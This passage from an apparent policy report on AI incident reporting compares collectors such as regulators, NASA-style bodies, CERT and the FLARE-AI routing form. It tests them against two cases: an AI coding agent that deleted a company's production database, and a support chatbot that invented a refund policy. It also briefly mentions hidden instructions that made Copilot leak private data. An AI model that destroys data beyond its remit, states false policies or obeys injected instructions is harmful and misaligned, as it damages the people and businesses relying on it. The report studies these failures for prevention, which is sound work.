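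The part that all public reports share should be small. It should give the dates, the model snapshot, the access route, the harm and the fixes in a standard format, so that readers can compare reports across products. The other fields can vary with the failure. A coding tool's report might add the last command and the age of the newest backup, while a support chatbot's might add the customer's question and the company's real policy.

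## Who should collect the reports?

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane asked other Cursor and Railway customers who had been through something similar to write to him. He was trying to rescue his own company, so he was badly placed to check and compare the replies and warn other people. An aggregator, a body that collects reports from many sources and shares the findings, should do that work. Several kinds of organisation could take it on, and a few already do part of it.

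### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven dimensions, each a choice for whoever sets it up. The last column gives a suggested answer for the booking company's false refund.

| Dimension | Options | For the false refund |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | The founders and the studio owner could both report; the recipient is the open question |
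| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four, since most applications with the fault have not yet cost anyone money |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that an analyst can ask the founders questions |
| Action after the report | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, regulatory action | Sharing and publishing, without names |

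The choices constrain each other. For example, a voluntary system for learning needs a recipient that cannot fine the reporter.

Wei and Heim also advise against relying on one kind of reporter when several parties hold the information. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and most state governments all contribute to reporting on pesticide injuries in US agriculture. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In the refund case, only the studio owner knows about the lost €600 and only the model provider knows what changed on its servers, so a form for developers alone would miss the provider's information.

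### Six possible collectors

The entries on trust in this table are inferences from how pilots, hospitals and companies behave, because there is little evidence on small developers.

| Collector | What it would see | Trust among small developers | Power to get a provider's data | Funding | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit public database | Published accounts and submissions | Moderate; it usually names companies | None | A sponsor and donors | Dependence on donors |
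| Regulator | What the law requires companies to report | Low | Strong, within its own law | Taxpayers | It may punish the people it wants to learn from |
| Neutral body without enforcement powers | Confidential reports from anyone | Probably the highest | None, unless a law grants it | Government | Dependence on the agency that pays |
| Industry sharing centre | Reports from members | High among members | Whatever members agree to | Members | A large member may have caused the problem |
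| Security coordinator | Vulnerabilities | High among security researchers; few founders know of it | None; it has to persuade | Mostly government | Priority for security cases |
| Model provider | Its own logs and its customers' complaints | Mixed; customers depend on it | It already has the data | Its own revenue | It would be reporting on its own product |

The public databases' independence from AI companies is an advantage, but it also limits the information they receive. Dixon and Frase reported in 2024 that the databases ran on volunteers and private donations, and that UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, sponsored the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim find that these databases lack industry support and often lack the information that safety learning requires, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They contrast this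 with a US directory of dam incidents, which receives material from federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations. A database editor who asks a model provider which snapshot produced a false refund has no comparable relationship to rely on.

A regulator can demand an answer only where the law gives it a role, and no AI law gives it one in the false refund. The founder would have a choice, and is unlikely to report a mistake to an inspector voluntarily. McGregor adds that a public record of harms can increase the legal liabilities of powerful companies, so a government would face a harder political fight to compile such a record than to collect reports of security flaws. He points to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to gather and distribute data on product hazards was hard to win and is still contested.

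A founder needn't fear punishment when reporting to a neutral body, which is why pilots send their reports to NASA and not the FAA. The nearest American proposal is H.R. 9333, the voluntary flaw-reporting bill. Under the House substitute text, the standards institute NIST would create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could have a university or research institution maintain it. NIST writes standards and does not fine anyone, so it could fill NASA's role fairly well.

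The bill would require NIST to build the flaw database, but for incidents NIST would only bring people together to consider a reporting process and assess whether one would be worth the cost. The founders could therefore report that their chatbot answers refund questions without a source, but the owner might have nowhere to report the €600 loss. The bill also gives NIST no power to obtain a provider's logs.

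The flaw-tracking bill sets no budget either. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, together with a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for NIST's AI centre. Representative Jay Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A database without analysts would have the same trouble English hospitals had with two million reports a year. The flaw-tracking bill's sponsors will have to start again unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

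Industry centres are usually faster. Banks and electricity companies already run information sharing and analysis centres, through which members warn each other about cyberattacks. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed one for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. The exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted in August 2026 would work similarly, with confidential reports within four business days. A three-person company might not have time to join such a group or attend its meetings. When the fault is in a member's product, that member also has a say in how soon outsiders hear about it.

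The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has long experience with single faults that affect many companies' products, a problem small developers share. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how experts at CERT and the institute's AI security response team review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue a CVE identifier. CERT would suit reports of the hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, but not reports of a chatbot inventing a refund policy, because that involves no attacker and no failed security rule.

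The model provider has the best evidence about its own model and could quickly compare complaints from many customers. It also has the most reason to keep the results quiet. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A provider should receive every report about its model because it has to fix the model, but someone else should also keep a copy.

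### One form with several recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is an alternative to choosing one collector. A reporter fills in a single form and chooses who receives it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations might otherwise spend a day or more on separate forms.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

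The site turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can process it. If the founders name a model, the site suggests sending the report to the model's developer and the relevant databases and coordinators. The founders can change these recipients, or download the file and send it themselves. The site keeps no copy by default.

Where reports are sent could greatly affect what each recipient knows. In the earlier example, one model fault produced false policies at 180 small companies in a month. Suppose 18 of them, a tenth, report it. If each company picks one of six recipients at random, each recipient gets about three reports and may well take them for unrelated mistakes. If every report goes to all six, each recipient has 18 and a much better chance of noticing that they involve the same model.

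FLARE-AI is designed not to store reports. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but it also means that nobody at the centre can see that 18 founders have described the same fault. The system only delivers reports, so somebody else still has to notice repeated faults, as NASA's analysts do.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest group was 14 academics. Nine experts came from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, bug bounty platforms, safety groups and other organisations. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The list of organisations does not include a small company that builds on someone else's model, so it is still unclear how easy the form would be for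 such a company to use.

Several of the organisations consulted have committed to connecting with the routing system. CERT is the clearest case, since Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE, CERT's platform for handling vulnerability reports, as one of FLARE-AI's pathways. Longpre and colleagues also name MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, and the model host Hugging Face as collaborators on dissemination. But organisations that took part in the design did not necessarily agree to accept reports. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, they called it a live demo that delivered reports to only "a few organizations", and said they were still building the remaining connections. The founders could already use it to prepare a report, but would need to check who would receive it.

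Two limits matter particularly to small developers. Longpre and colleagues' list of future work includes flaws that spread through a supply chain, for instance from an API into the products that depend on it, so the vendor of the founders' chatbot kit might never hear about the report. The system also does not format reports for regulators, so a company with a legal deadline would still have to file separately.

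### Compulsory, voluntary and public reports

Dixon and Frase propose a system with three reporting channels, which they call a federated hybrid. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, easy way to report. One federal authority would set the minimum contents of every report, and other agencies and non-profits could add fields for their own sectors. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

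They combine the channels because each has gaps on its own. Compulsory reports cover only what the law lists, voluntary ones depend on willing companies, and the public cannot report what it does not see. With a shared minimum, an analyst could connect the founders' voluntary report with the studio owner's complaint and count one loss instead of two. The plan needs a central authority, but the United States has moved the other way since 2024, with separate state laws that set different deadlines.

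The Future Society's proposal for a national database makes a similar distinction. The group told Bloomberg Government that reporting would be compulsory for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also supported a database. Reporting would be voluntary for both the PocketOS deletion and the false refund. Representative Moran's bill would not cover either company, because the duty described in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) applies only to developers of advanced AI systems.

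Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and gather information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. His objection is strong against forcing 180 companies to write up the same false policy, but weaker against a voluntary channel, which places no burden on a company until it decides to report, although the public still pays for the analysts' time.

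McGregor's June 2026 advice to companies is less demanding. He wants them to have their lawyers and engineers work together and to collect incidents internally. He notes that many already keep "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. A small developer can collect incidents with a support inbox and a spreadsheet.

McGregor tells governments to start with AI security incidents, and to label the data that way so nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm. Governments already know how to coordinate security reports, and the politics are easier. They could collect other kinds of reports once they had the staff and experience. He sees H.R. 9333 as compatible with this approach because it starts with definitions and voluntary reports.

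This is probably the right way to get a bill passed. But no attacker was involved in the PocketOS deletion or the false refund, so a collector that puts security first could reasonably reject reports of both. The small developers affected might then wait years for the second stage.

### Would the warning have reached PocketOS?

The other Railway customer's loss on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database through the same API operation, gives these proposals a practical test. For a collector to prevent the second loss, these steps had to happen in time:

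1. The customer or a Railway employee sends the collector a report.
2. The collector accepts it, although it mentions no AI.
3. An analyst sees that the missing delay endangers other customers.
4. The collector warns Railway or its customers.
5. Railway adds a delay, or Crane reads the warning.
6. If the warning went to customers, Crane acts on it.

If each step had an 80% chance of happening in time, the five-step route through Railway would have had about a one-in-three chance of working (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the six-step route through customers about one in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is generous, because for most of the candidates at least one step was far less likely than that.

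| Collector | Where the warning would probably have stopped | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI database | Step 2: no known AI system was involved | No |
| Regulator | Step 1 under AI law. A data breach notice might have been due by 16 April, but it need not have explained the API | No |
| Neutral body | Step 5, if it accepted ordinary software accidents; otherwise step 2 | Possibly, by a day or so |
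| Industry sharing centre | Step 1: Railway's support staff regarded the deletion as documented behaviour | Only if Railway reported it and PocketOS received members' warnings |
| Security coordinator | Step 2: the API had done what its documentation described | Probably not |
| Model provider | Step 1: nothing connected the loss to a model | No |
| FLARE-AI | Step 2: the form is for flaws in AI systems | No |

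A neutral body comes closest, but the timing is still tight. If the customer had reported the loss on Tuesday 14 April to a body that worked at NASA's pace, with analysts reading each report within five working days, they would have read it by 21 April. Railway took up to four days after the PocketOS deletion to announce its 48-hour delay. If it had acted as quickly on an alert without a viral post, the delay would have arrived on 25 April, a day too late. There would have been enough time if an analyst had read the report on the first morning.

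CERT would also have been slow to warn the public. It usually publishes 45 days after the first report, to give vendors time to prepare a fix, so a report made on 14 April would have been published on 29 May. It would have contacted Railway much earlier, but only if it had treated a documented feature as a vulnerability.

Railway was best placed to act, though it is not one of the usual candidates. It had the report on the day of the loss or soon afterwards, it knew which customers used its API, and it could change the API itself. In antjanlaban's thread, the employee identified the problem, writing that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Yet when Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Cooper, about his own deletion, Cooper answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". He may have meant the agent's behaviour rather than the API's. If he meant the API, the warning had not reached him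 from Railway's support desk, and an outside collector would have been trying to fix a communication failure inside one company.

Railway's staff did connect the customer's request with an urgent copy the customer had posted, and the employee asked them not to create duplicates. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) later marked the copy as solved without a reply. The more useful connection was with another customer's loss of a volume through Terraform earlier in 2026, since in both cases a deletion made outside the dashboard turned out to be permanent.

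### How clear was the warning?

The incident looks much clearer now than it did in April, when anyone who read the thread would have seen a customer's mistake with an operation that Railway had documented as permanent. The thread did not mention tokens, so an alert based on it would have left out what surprised Crane most, how much his own token could do.

Crane might have read such an alert and sensibly ignored it, because as far as he knew, nothing at PocketOS deleted volumes through the API. The alert would have helped him only if it had also included advice to keep a recent backup somewhere else, and people tend to put off following that advice even when they agree with it.

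An analyst would also have had to pick this report out of many others. In February 2026 NASA issued about one alert for every 246 reports. At that rate, a collector of software accidents would have had to choose the 13 April loss over some 245 other cases, several of them probably more dramatic. If it had instead issued an alert for every report, and received 300 reports of lost data in those eleven days, developers would have had about 27 alerts a day and soon stopped reading them.

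Sending the alert to Railway alone avoids most of these difficulties. Someone only had to notice that Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website but offered no such window for deletions made by programs. They didn't need to foresee an AI agent or know what PocketOS kept in its files. A host could find such gaps without an outside collector if, whenever its support staff told a customer that data was gone for good, they also told the engineers responsible for the operation that deleted it.
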